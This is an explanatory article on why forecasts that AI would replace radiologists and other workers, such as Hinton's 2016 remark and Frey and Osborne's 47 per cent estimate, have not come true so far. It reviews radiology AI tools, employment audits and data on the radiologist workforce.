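# Why forecasts that AI would replace radiologists and other workers failed, and what decides which occupations are automated

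## The radiology prediction and the terms needed to judge it

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In October 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because software would soon interpret the images better than radiologists do. The number of radiologists grew instead. His remark has become the standard example of a failed forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would eliminate an occupation, and people still disagree about what the failure means.

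Hinton made the remark at a one-day conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. About 600 delegates came, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), and Hinton shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other pioneers of the field. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, remembers nobody objecting and admits that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

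Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes Hinton's prediction. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but not yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (the training of large neural networks on many examples) would outdo them within five years, because it would get far more experience than they could. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in October 2026.

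Hinton has corrected himself several times. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong on timing but not on direction (reported in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expected a radiologist and an AI system to interpret most images together. Two months later, in a conversation recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he put his error at "about a factor of three", added that he didn't mean exactly three, and partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism. Taken literally, that factor moves his predicted date to about 2031.

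In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), Hinton said he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had pictured a radiologist as being like a former student of his with a medical degree, who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted of interpreting scans. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI specialist in San Francisco, makes the same point in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

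The "image analysis only" correction makes only half of Hinton's 2016 remark defensible. Gans separates the prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, from the prescription, that medical schools and hospitals should stop training people. Hinton had expertise on the prediction, but the prescription also depended on the rest of radiologists' work and, because training is slow, on how many radiologists patients would need many years later. A doctor who was a junior in college when Hinton made the remark was still only in the second year of residency when writing about it in The New Republic in 2024.

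### What a radiologist does

A radiologist looks for abnormalities on a scan, checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, tells the treating doctor and signs a report. Radiologists also review incoming orders, change how scans are to be done, oversee examinations, and teach residents and the technologists who run the machines. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. That figure is old and covers only hospital staff. A reader objected under the essay that many radiologists now work remotely and do little but read scans, so radiologists like Hinton's student do exist, though they are not typical.

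A *task* is one piece of work with its own result, such as reading a chest X-ray. An *occupation* is a group of jobs that official statistics count together, such as radiologist or paralegal, and each job is made up of many tasks. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. If an occupation consisted of ten tasks and software could do or speed up four of them, its exposure would be 40 per cent. This figure is not a forecast about jobs, although people often read it as one.

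*Automation* means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. *Augmentation* means that a machine helps a person who still does the task, as when software marks a suspicious spot and the radiologist decides what it is. *Displacement* is a fall in the demand for workers in an occupation because machines do its tasks. If hospitals needed fewer radiologists because patients had moved away, that would not be displacement.

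### What the software can do in late 2026

In the years after Hinton's remark, most imaging software was built to answer one question about one kind of image. Developers trained each model on scans that doctors had marked up by hand for a single finding, such as lung nodules. As recently as September 2025, Mousa wrote that every new question required a new model.

That is no longer true, at least for the abdomen. In September 2026 Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, and a group of hospitals published in *Science* a single model, DAMO RADAR, that checks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal structures. According to the abstract of *RADAR*, the model was trained on more than 400,000 CT examinations using the reports doctors had already written, with no manual labeling. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), reports that the model's average AUC was 0.913 across nearly 40,000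 real-world examinations. Roughly, this means that if one patient with a condition and one without it are picked at random, the model gives the sick patient the higher score about 91 times in 100. On scans from 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. The three who did slightly better than the model were all senior.

NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin, like RADAR a general model for abdominal CT, beat specialised tools at the tasks they were built for. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists tools used in ordinary practice that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, prioritise urgent scans and in some cases draft a preliminary interpretation. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and Knowable Magazine puts radiology's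 share at three quarters.

The software has improved a great deal recently, so the explanation that radiologists have kept their jobs because it isn't good enough may be out of date. But the 26 radiologists in the RADAR test were judging CT images, whereas a working radiologist can usually also draw on the patient's complaint, history and laboratory results. DAMO Academy compares the model to navigation software and offers it as an aid to the doctor who makes the diagnosis.

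### Four claims inside one forecast

"Stop training radiologists" runs together four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false:

- A machine beats people on a test of the task.
- A machine does the task autonomously in ordinary use, with nobody checking each case.
- The task leaves the occupation, so that its members no longer do it.
- Employment in the occupation falls.

AI models have outperformed radiologists in tests for most of the decade. Mousa recounts that CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Researchers usually score such tests on *sensitivity*, the share of sick people a test flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported in 2025 that a stomach cancer model called Grape had a sensitivity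 of 85.1 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent, well ahead of the radiologists in the comparison.

Those figures are easy to misread, because a model can beat radiologists on both and still leave plenty of work for people. Suppose that 10,000 people have the test and 100 of them have stomach cancer (an invented rate). The model finds 85 of the 100 and misses 15. It also flags 3.2 per cent of the 9,900 people without it, which is about 317 false alarms. Of the roughly 400 people it flags, only about one in five has the cancer, and somebody has to find out which ones do.

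A tool that is more accurate on average does not make radiologists redundant, because people and software make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that catches 95 per cent of lung nodules where radiologists catch 90. The radiologists will still find some of the 5 per cent that the tool misses. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would catch 99.5 per cent. The real gain is smaller because some nodules are hard for both to detect, but it explains why a hospital might buy the tool and keep its radiologists.

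Autonomous operation is much rarer than success on tests. The FDA distinguishes software that assists a physician, who must still read the scan and sign, from software that works without one, and sets much stricter requirements for the latter. IDx-DR is one of the few products authorized to work without a physician. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the photographs must reach a set resolution. If glare or poor focus spoils them, the software must stop and send the patient to an eye-care professional. The software works alone within those limits, but eye-care professionals still do the task for every patient outside them.

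For a task that has gone, or nearly gone, a better place to look is the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its radiology department uses more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, and one of them measures the volume of kidneys, a slow job that staff once did by hand. Over the same years the clinic's radiologists went from about 260 to more than 400. One prosperous employer can grow at the expense of others, so this says little about the occupation as a whole, but it is a clean example of a task being automated while employment rises. (Nationally the number of active radiologists grew by about 10 per cent in ten years, an economist told Fortune (2026).)

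By rough arithmetic, automating all image reading would leave most of a radiologist's work in place. If software took over all image interpretation and the amount of other work stayed the same, the 36 per cent figure implies that hospitals would need 36 per cent fewer radiologist hours. That would be a disaster for the radiologists affected, but it would not end the occupation, and a rise of about 56 per cent in the total work would cancel it. Augmentation can also reduce the need for staff, by a smaller amount. Radiologists who used RADAR's prompts in the study spent 30.7 per cent less time on each case, and their sensitivity rose by about 10 per cent. If that saving held for every kind of scan, which nobody has shown, it would free about 11 per cent of the working time of the hospital radiologists in the 2012 study.

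Hinton's position is clearer when these claims are separated. In 2016 he offered evidence that machines would outperform radiologists on tests, and gave advice that made sense only if employment was about to fall. Since 2025 he has defended a position between those two. He told Big Technology that AI will end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases". This is a forecast that AI will operate autonomously and that most scan reading will leave the occupation. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know for sure.

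### Two lessons from the same case

Much of the commentary takes the episode as proof that forecasts of job loss are unreliable. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* presents the job, in its full title, as a case study of why AI won't replace human workers. Fortune's article of May 2026 suggests that warnings about replacement may be oversold. In November, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) cited the old remark alongside a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison is slightly odd, since technologists operate the scanners and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the results. Such pieces usually argue against a newer forecast. Chicago Booth Review, for instance, moves from Hinton to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that AI could eliminate half of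 entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

Gans makes the best argument for this lesson by comparing radiology to a canary in a coal mine. A canary can die for many reasons, so a dead one proves little, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe. Radiology looked like the occupation at clearest risk because it relies on digital images and pattern recognition, yet it is thriving. The argument depends on radiology having been as unprotected as it looked. Another reader of Mousa's essay doubted that it was, and thought regulation and payment rules explain more of the outcome than the work itself does. If that is right, software developers, who have no such protection, should expect a different outcome.

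The other lesson drawn from the forecast, that it was early, can't be tested if the deadline keeps moving. Five years became ten within Hinton's original remark and about fifteen by 2025. Hinton himself told Big Technology that he was "way early", and he has a point about capability. Knowable Magazine credits him with prescience for seeing that software would match or exceed physicians at reading some images. But he could be early about that and still never be right about the number of radiologists.

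Ten years of rising employment could mean that something lasting about the work protects radiologists, or that hospitals, regulators and insurers have been slow to adapt. Occupations that forecasters said would be automated longer ago can help distinguish these explanations, because any such delay has had time to end.

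## How forecasts about named occupations have turned out

Forecasts that machines will take over people's work are about as old as AI research. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The usual source is Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which puts the deadline in 1985, but Handel's *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work* dates the forecast to 1960. In 1958 Simon also predicted that a computer would beat the world's best chess player within ten years, which took about forty. Machines still cannot do all the work that people can.

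Forecasts that name occupations are more useful than forecasts about all work at once, because government statisticians regularly count the people in each occupation. If radiologists still have jobs only because automation has been delayed, the occupations that forecasters named in the early 2010s should be shrinking by now.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The best-known forecast of this kind is *The Future of Employment*. In it, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47 per cent of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Handel counted more than 6,800 citations of the study and its 2017 journal version by late 2020.

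They began with a workshop in Oxford's engineering department, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations 1 or 0. A 1 meant that existing equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about, using information from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals, accountants and insurance underwriters. Physicians and surgeons got a 0, three years before Hinton's remark.

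That left more than 600 occupations without a label. Frey and Osborne argued that three "engineering bottlenecks" still limited what machines could do, and they chose nine O*NET ratings to represent them. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation, such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room. Originality and fine arts represented creative intelligence, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly into crates is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

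Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings. For each of 702 occupations, it calculated a hidden score *f* and converted it into a probability with the formula $P = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of 0.7 or higher as high-risk. These occupations accounted for 47 per cent of total employment in 2010.

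The probability is roughly the chance that the Oxford workshop would have given the occupation a 1, meaning automatable. Roofers score 0.90 because their nine ratings resemble those of occupations the experts had marked as automatable. The method did not require anyone involved to know of a machine that could roof a house, and it used no data on occupations that machines had actually taken over.

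Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent is an estimate of what technology could do, not a forecast of job losses. They acknowledged that other factors drive decisions to automate, and wrote in the journal version that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But the same article describes high-scoring occupations as likely to go "relatively soon" and gives a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two", so readers had some reason to take it for a forecast about jobs. Counting from 2013, that horizon ends between 2023 and 2033.

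Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the weakest part of the method was its first step, labelling the occupations. The workshop had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O*NET task list includes interviewing staff, inspecting inventory and advising managers on controls. The experts had also been told to assume that the data existed, but collecting data is a large part of many jobs. The classifier's results contradicted the theory that manual dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, because occupations that needed more of it got higher risk scores on average.

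The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the high-risk share from 48 to 64 per cent, and raising it to 0.9 reduces the share to 31 per cent. (Their 48 differs slightly from the original 47 because they used figures for employees only.) They are also sceptical of a rival estimate of 9 per cent by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, which used workers' own reports of their tasks. They attribute most of the gap to coarse data, which sorted all American workers into just 39 groups.

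### How well the scores predicted employment

Coelli and Borland then compared the scores with employment growth from 2013 to 2018 in 701 of the 702 occupations (the government publishes no figure for hunters and trappers). Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in high-risk occupations and about 10.9 per cent in the rest, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The full scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with growth 6.6 percentage points slower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

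The scores added little to an older and simpler way of classifying occupations. Since 2003 economists have sorted occupations by whether the work is routine (following well-defined procedures) and whether it is cognitive or manual. When Coelli and Borland controlled for these categories, the effect of the scores shrank to 2.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores alone explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations, the older categories alone explained 8.2 per cent, and the two together explained 8.4 per cent. Routine cognitive work, mostly clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1 per cent, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent.

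Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home, stand out among the misses. Frey and Osborne had rated the occupation at high risk of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

A year later, a Philadelphia Fed study, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020), reached a more favourable result. It grouped the occupations into 100 broader categories and looked at how their shares of the workforce changed from 2010 to 2019. The Frey and Osborne scores explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in those changes, and the government's own projections explained 25.6 per cent. Together they explained 33.9 per cent, so the scores added some information that the official projections lacked.

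The two results are probably compatible. Atalay also found a correlation of 0.79 between the scores and a measure of routine work, where 1 would be a perfect match. The combined test left that measure out, so what the scores added to the official projections may have been mostly information economists already had about which jobs are routine.

ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 article from a Washington think tank that wants more automation, used a cruder method and compared the two ends of the list. Insurance underwriters, at the top for risk, grew by 16.4 per cent between 2013 and the end of 2021, while recreational therapists, at the bottom, shrank by 8.9 per cent. The underwriters are an embarrassing miss because the workshop had labelled them by hand as one of the cases it was confident about. But two occupations out of 702 prove little, and choosing telemarketers (score 0.99) would have suggested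 the opposite. ITIF's more useful figure is a weak correlation of 0.26 across all the occupations, in the direction that Frey and Osborne expected, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation.

### The occupations that writers chose as examples

Most writers on automation mention a few occupations that seem obviously doomed rather than scoring hundreds. In 2022 Michael Handel, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, looked up what had happened to 27 occupations that widely cited works had used in this way. Handel separated those that only robots and recent AI could plausibly have affected from those that older computing had already changed. From 2008 to 2018, employment in the first group grew by 13.9 per cent, about twice as fast as employment overall (6.6 per cent). Employment in the second grew by 2.7 per cent.

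In 2012 a San Francisco startup demonstrated a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour, and commentators talked of losing a quarter to a half of fast-food jobs by about 2030. But the number of fast-food and counter workers rose by 29.7 per cent between 2008 and 2018. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose by 8.9 per cent over the same decade. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, yet there were almost exactly as many maids and housekeepers in 2018 as in 2008. In several of these cases, growing demand may have outweighed whatever labour the machines saved.

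Some occupations did shrink steeply, mostly in the second group. Employment fell by 41.3 per cent among computer programmers, 28.3 per cent among journalists and 20.5 per cent among ticket agents. But the bureau's researchers attribute the fall in programmers mostly to offshoring, and many news organisations had lost readers and advertising to the internet well before software could write a story. Ticket agents had been losing jobs faster in the previous decade, when websites first took over their work.

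Handel also calculated how unusual mass displacement would be. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter in each of two decades loses 44 per cent of its jobs. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15 per cent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9 per cent of the jobs. Frey and Osborne never forecast such a decline, but many people who quoted them did.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, is the most recent audit and covers 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024, the years in which generative AI arrived. On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk, fell by 6 per cent in a moderate group (scores from 0.3 up to 0.7) and rose by 8 per cent in the low-risk group. Wages rose by 21 to 26 per cent in all three groups.

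The moderate group did worse than the high-risk group because the averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, and one of the 36 high-risk occupations, fashion and other models, grew by 131 per cent. Without models, the high-risk average drops to about −6 per cent, the same as the moderate group's. The scores then separate safe occupations from the rest, but don't separate moderate-risk occupations from high-risk ones.

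The 70 occupations come from the two ends of a 2025 ranking, so they are not a cross-section of the economy. Tomlinson and colleagues made the ranking by using 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to estimate how much of each occupation's work such a system can help with or do. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by about 4 per cent in occupations near the top, such as writing, sales and customer service, and fell slightly in those at the bottom, which are mostly physical work. If chatbots were simply replacing workers, one would expect the opposite, although employment in the top group did slip a little in 2024 after peaking in 2023.

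Nine occupations have figures both in Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008–18) and in the tables that Broady and colleagues compiled (2019–24):

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Change 2008–18 | Change 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% | −51% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | −3% | −3% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | +1% | +28% |
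| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | 0% | −8% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | −21% | +3% |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.58 | +30% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49% | −9% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 0.07 | −28% | −6% |

Customer service representatives and interpreters were two of the best counterexamples to the automation forecasts in the first period, but both occupations shrank in the second. Both involve the kind of work that language models are good at, and interpreters have the highest Copilot score of all 70 occupations. In 2022 the official projection was still that the number of interpreters and translators would grow by 20 per cent by 2029.

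This could be the beginning of displacement, but the comparison is rough. The earlier figures include self-employed people and the later ones don't, and many translators are freelancers. The second period also includes the pandemic. The number of financial advisors, who were also said to be threatened by software, grew by about 30 per cent in both periods.

### Short windows and broad categories

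None of these audits covers the full twenty years that Frey and Osborne's forecast allowed. Coelli and Borland's data cover five years and ITIF's cover about eight, so neither could show whether the occupations will disappear in the late 2020s. The newest employment figures in any of the audits are from 2024, when people mostly used AI by typing questions to a chatbot. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves came later, so the audits provide almost no evidence about them.

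Another problem is that official job categories combine different kinds of work. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks start from about three million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but that category includes delivery and sales drivers. The heavy-truck category has about 1.7 million drivers, some of whom drive cement mixers around town rather than trailers on highways. Only about a fifth of stockers and order fillers work in the warehousing industry, where robots are most common. A category's total can hide the loss of one kind of job if another kind grows. It can also hide a fall that affects only new hires, so some researchers now look at young workers separately.

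None of the audits can say why an occupation grew or shrank, either.

### Work that forecasters thought was safe

Forecasters have just as often made the opposite mistake of judging a task too hard to automate, and driving is the classic example. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce a driver's left turn across oncoming traffic. A year later five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile off-road race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In October 2010 Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

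Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules, but they mistook the limits of one programming method for the limits of computers. Engineers didn't need to write down the rules because they could train the software on examples. As Handel points out, the winner of the 2005 race depended on machine learning rather than hand-coded rules.

Frey and Osborne quote the left-turn passage as a warning against underestimating machines, but then overestimate them by writing that truck driving would soon be automated. According to Atalay, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, so the sceptics of 2004 were wrong to doubt that machines could drive, but automation has taken longer than the enthusiasts of 2012 and 2013 predicted.

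Frey and Osborne made a mistake about creative work similar to Levy and Murnane's. They gave writers and authors a score of 0.038 and editors 0.055, which marked both occupations as very safe from automation. Two of their reasons were that a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke, and that people can't state what they value in creative work clearly enough to program it. Language models got round both obstacles by learning from huge amounts of human writing. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, as at least as funny as jokes by humans.

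Social intelligence held up little better as a barrier to automation, at least in tests. In 2013 Frey and Osborne cited an annual contest in which no chat program had passed for a person. By 2025 researchers at the University of Geneva had given several language models standard tests of emotional intelligence, and the models averaged 82 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. This is weaker evidence than the jokes, because a good score on such a test does not show that a model can comfort a patient.

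The clearest case is programming, which Broady and colleagues list among the kinds of work that Frey and Osborne had mostly considered fairly safe. Spotify has since said that most of its developers only review AI-written code, and Anthropic estimates from its own usage data that AI could automate nearly 75 per cent of programmers' tasks.

Frey and Osborne badly underestimated how well machines would write text and code, but they were about right on the number of writers, at least up to 2024. From 2019 to 2024, the number of writers and authors rose by 4 per cent and the number of editors fell by 1 per cent. The number of technical writers, whom the workshop had confidently marked as automatable, rose by 9 per cent. Employment in these occupations over five years depends on more than whether a machine can produce the text.

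Official forecasters have also wrongly expected some jobs to be safe. In 2010 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 per cent over the next decade, but Atalay reports that it fell by almost half. The bureau had previously projected a fall of 11 per cent from 2008 to 2018, so its economists had become more optimistic about telemarketing while the occupation was shrinking.

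The decline in telemarketing jobs looks like Frey and Osborne's most successful forecast, but automation may not have caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the losses up to 2018 mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID, which made people harder to reach. Employment then halved again between 2019 and 2024. Broady and colleagues see this as fitting Frey and Osborne's theory because software can now do much of the work, but their data can't separate the effect of software from that of call blocking.

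The bureau and the Oxford researchers tend to err in opposite directions because they judge technologies by different criteria. Handel explains that the bureau's staff look for evidence that employers are introducing a technology and that it is spreading, not just that it is feasible. This keeps them from overestimating the effect of inventions like hamburger machines, but it makes them late when something changes quickly. Frey and Osborne considered only feasibility, so they could not distinguish a machine that employers would buy next year from one they would not buy for decades.

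### Sixty years of the census

The US census covers a longer period than any of the audits. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, but automation was the main reason for only one, elevator operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, citing Quartz, attributes the other disappearances to falling demand (32 occupations) and obsolete technology (five). Boardinghouse keepers disappeared for the first reason and telegraph operators for the second.

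Bessen counted only occupations that disappeared completely, so the count is weaker evidence than people suggest when they quote it as proof that automation doesn't destroy occupations. Typesetters lost most of their work when designers began composing pages on their own computers, and telephone operators dwindled too, but an occupation that shrinks by 90 per cent still exists. The distinction between automation and obsolescence is also slight, and it would not have mattered to a telegraph operator who lost a job to the telephone. Bessen does establish that in sixty years of heavy automation, machines almost never took over every task in an occupation. The Oxford workshop had been asked to predict exactly that kind of complete takeover, and by the time Bessen wrote in 2016, none of the 37 occupations it had marked with a 1 had been completely automated.

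Three years was too short for a fair test, though. According to Fox News, inventors had an automatic elevator by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable riding in one. For most of that time, a forecast that machines would replace elevator operators would have looked as wrong as Hinton's does now.

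## What happened to radiologists after 2016

The United States has more radiologists than when Hinton advised against training any more of them, and they are busier and better paid. Their number has grown slowly, by about 10 per cent in ten years, while their pay has risen much faster. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Medscape study that put their average salary at $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Mousa gives a lower average for 2025 of $520,000, which is still 48 per cent more than in 2015, apparently without adjusting for inflation.

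Employers still struggle to hire them. In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. (RadBoard.io makes its living from recruitment, so an official count would be better.)

Medical graduates ignored Hinton's advice too. They compete for places in residency, the hospital training that in radiology often lasts five or six years, through a national system called the Match. APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, counted the places in diagnostic radiology up to 2025, and AuntMinnie (2026) gives the results for 2026:

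| Year | Places offered | Places unfilled | Places per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 55 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 | 61 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 64 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 | 60 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 50 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 | 52 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 20 | 57 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 | about 62 |

Even in 2020, the worst year, only about 3 per cent of places went unfilled. In 2026 programmes filled 97.6 per cent of their places, compared with just over 93 per cent across all specialties, according to the NRMP (2026), which runs the Match. Including interventional radiology, whose doctors carry out procedures guided by live images, programmes offered 1,478 places, 5 per cent more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

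However, the number of applicants to diagnostic radiology has dropped by 15.5 per cent since 2023, while the number applying to residencies of any kind has fallen by only about 2 per cent. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing radiologists may put students off. That is plausible, but APDR's figures don't show why people apply. The ratio of places to applicants was slightly worse in 2020 and recovered within three years.

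### More scans and longer queues

The average American radiologist's caseload rose by about 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures Quiroz-Gutierrez cites from the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. In 2026, however, the Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that Americans' use of imaging had declined, so the country had met its needs without more radiologists.

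The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which the American College of Radiology set up, published a rebuttal in October. Gonzalez (2026) explains in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* that Cutler's article relied heavily on a study of the years 2003 to 2016, and that changes in Medicare's billing codes had affected how that study counted scans. Vijay Rao, a co-author of the study, said nobody should use it as evidence about demand today. The institute has an obvious interest in showing that radiologists are scarce, but data that end in 2016 can't show what happened afterwards, and the institute cites Medicare records showing substantial growth in CT and MRI since then.

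Waiting times are also evidence against Cutler, because queues usually shorten when demand for a service falls. Researchers at the institute measured how long patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, waited for someone to interpret their scans. Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* puts the average at about 2.2 hours in 2014 and 4.6 hours in 2023, based on more than 2.5 million scans. The wait for CT results roughly quadrupled. By 2024 the overall average was about six hours, 177 per cent above its 2014 level, and 92 per cent of the increase had come since 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*.

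Britain has a more complete record, because the Royal College of Radiologists surveys the head of every radiology department each year and all of them reply. In June 2026 its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimated that the country was short of 2,313 full-time consultants (senior specialists), or 32 per cent of the number it needed. Over the previous five years the volume of complex scans grew by an average of 5.9 per cent a year and the workforce by 3.9 per cent, which increased the number of complex scans per radiologist by about 10 per cent over the five years.

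The college's shortfall of 2,313 posts is an estimate of what safe care requires, and hospitals are not trying to fill them all. In 2025, 38 per cent of departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share in 2024. Hospitals also spent £362 million on private reporting companies, extra paid sessions and temporary doctors, which the college says would have covered the salaries of more than 3,000 consultants. The money for the work evidently exists, though often not in the budget for permanent staff. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that nearly a million scan results in England still took longer than a month.

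The people who operate the scanners are scarce too, at least around San Francisco. O'Donnell and Jones based their November 2026 figure of 600 missing technologists on data from the company Lightcast. It compared the Bay Area's 2,920 or so technologists with the number it would expect in a labour market of that size. Over the past year, employers there made about one hire for every four jobs they advertised, even though the job pays a median of $142,000 and doesn't require a bachelor's degree. Retirements could make the gap worse, since about 600 technologists are 55 or older. The estimate is weak evidence about the country, because it covers one region and both men run training programmes for this kind of work. Software that interprets scans doesn't help much with this shortage, because somebody still has to position the patient and run the machine.

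### How far AI has spread

By the end of 2016, the FDA had authorized 60 of the medical devices it now lists as using AI. The list had 1,614 devices by its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and radiology still accounted for about three quarters of them. The FDA authorized 335 in 2025. It finds devices for the list by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is incomplete. The list also does not show whether any hospital uses the devices.

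Estimates of how many radiologists use AI depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a survey of 215 breast-imaging specialists, about 47 per cent of whom had introduced software to detect cancer. Antonopoulos, in the Radiological Society of North America's daily bulletin, describes a network of 20 imaging centres where 91 per cent of radiologists had used AI tools, mostly on scans of bones and joints. That network is probably ahead of most others, since it published a study of its own AI programme.

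Radiologists may no longer be unusual in using AI. The American Medical Association found that 81 per cent of all US physicians used it in 2026, up from 38 per cent in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. These physicians mostly use it to summarise research and write clinical notes, so the figure isn't comparable with rates of use for image-reading software.

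The British census has the best evidence on how AI affects workload. Three quarters of UK departments used AI in 2025, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. According to *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 58 per cent of departments used AI to point out features on scans, 13 per cent to draw up staff rotas, 12 per cent to manage referrals and appointments, and 11 per cent to draft reports. Only one department in five said that AI had reduced its workload. Among departments that used it to help interpret images, nearly three quarters reported no effect on workload.

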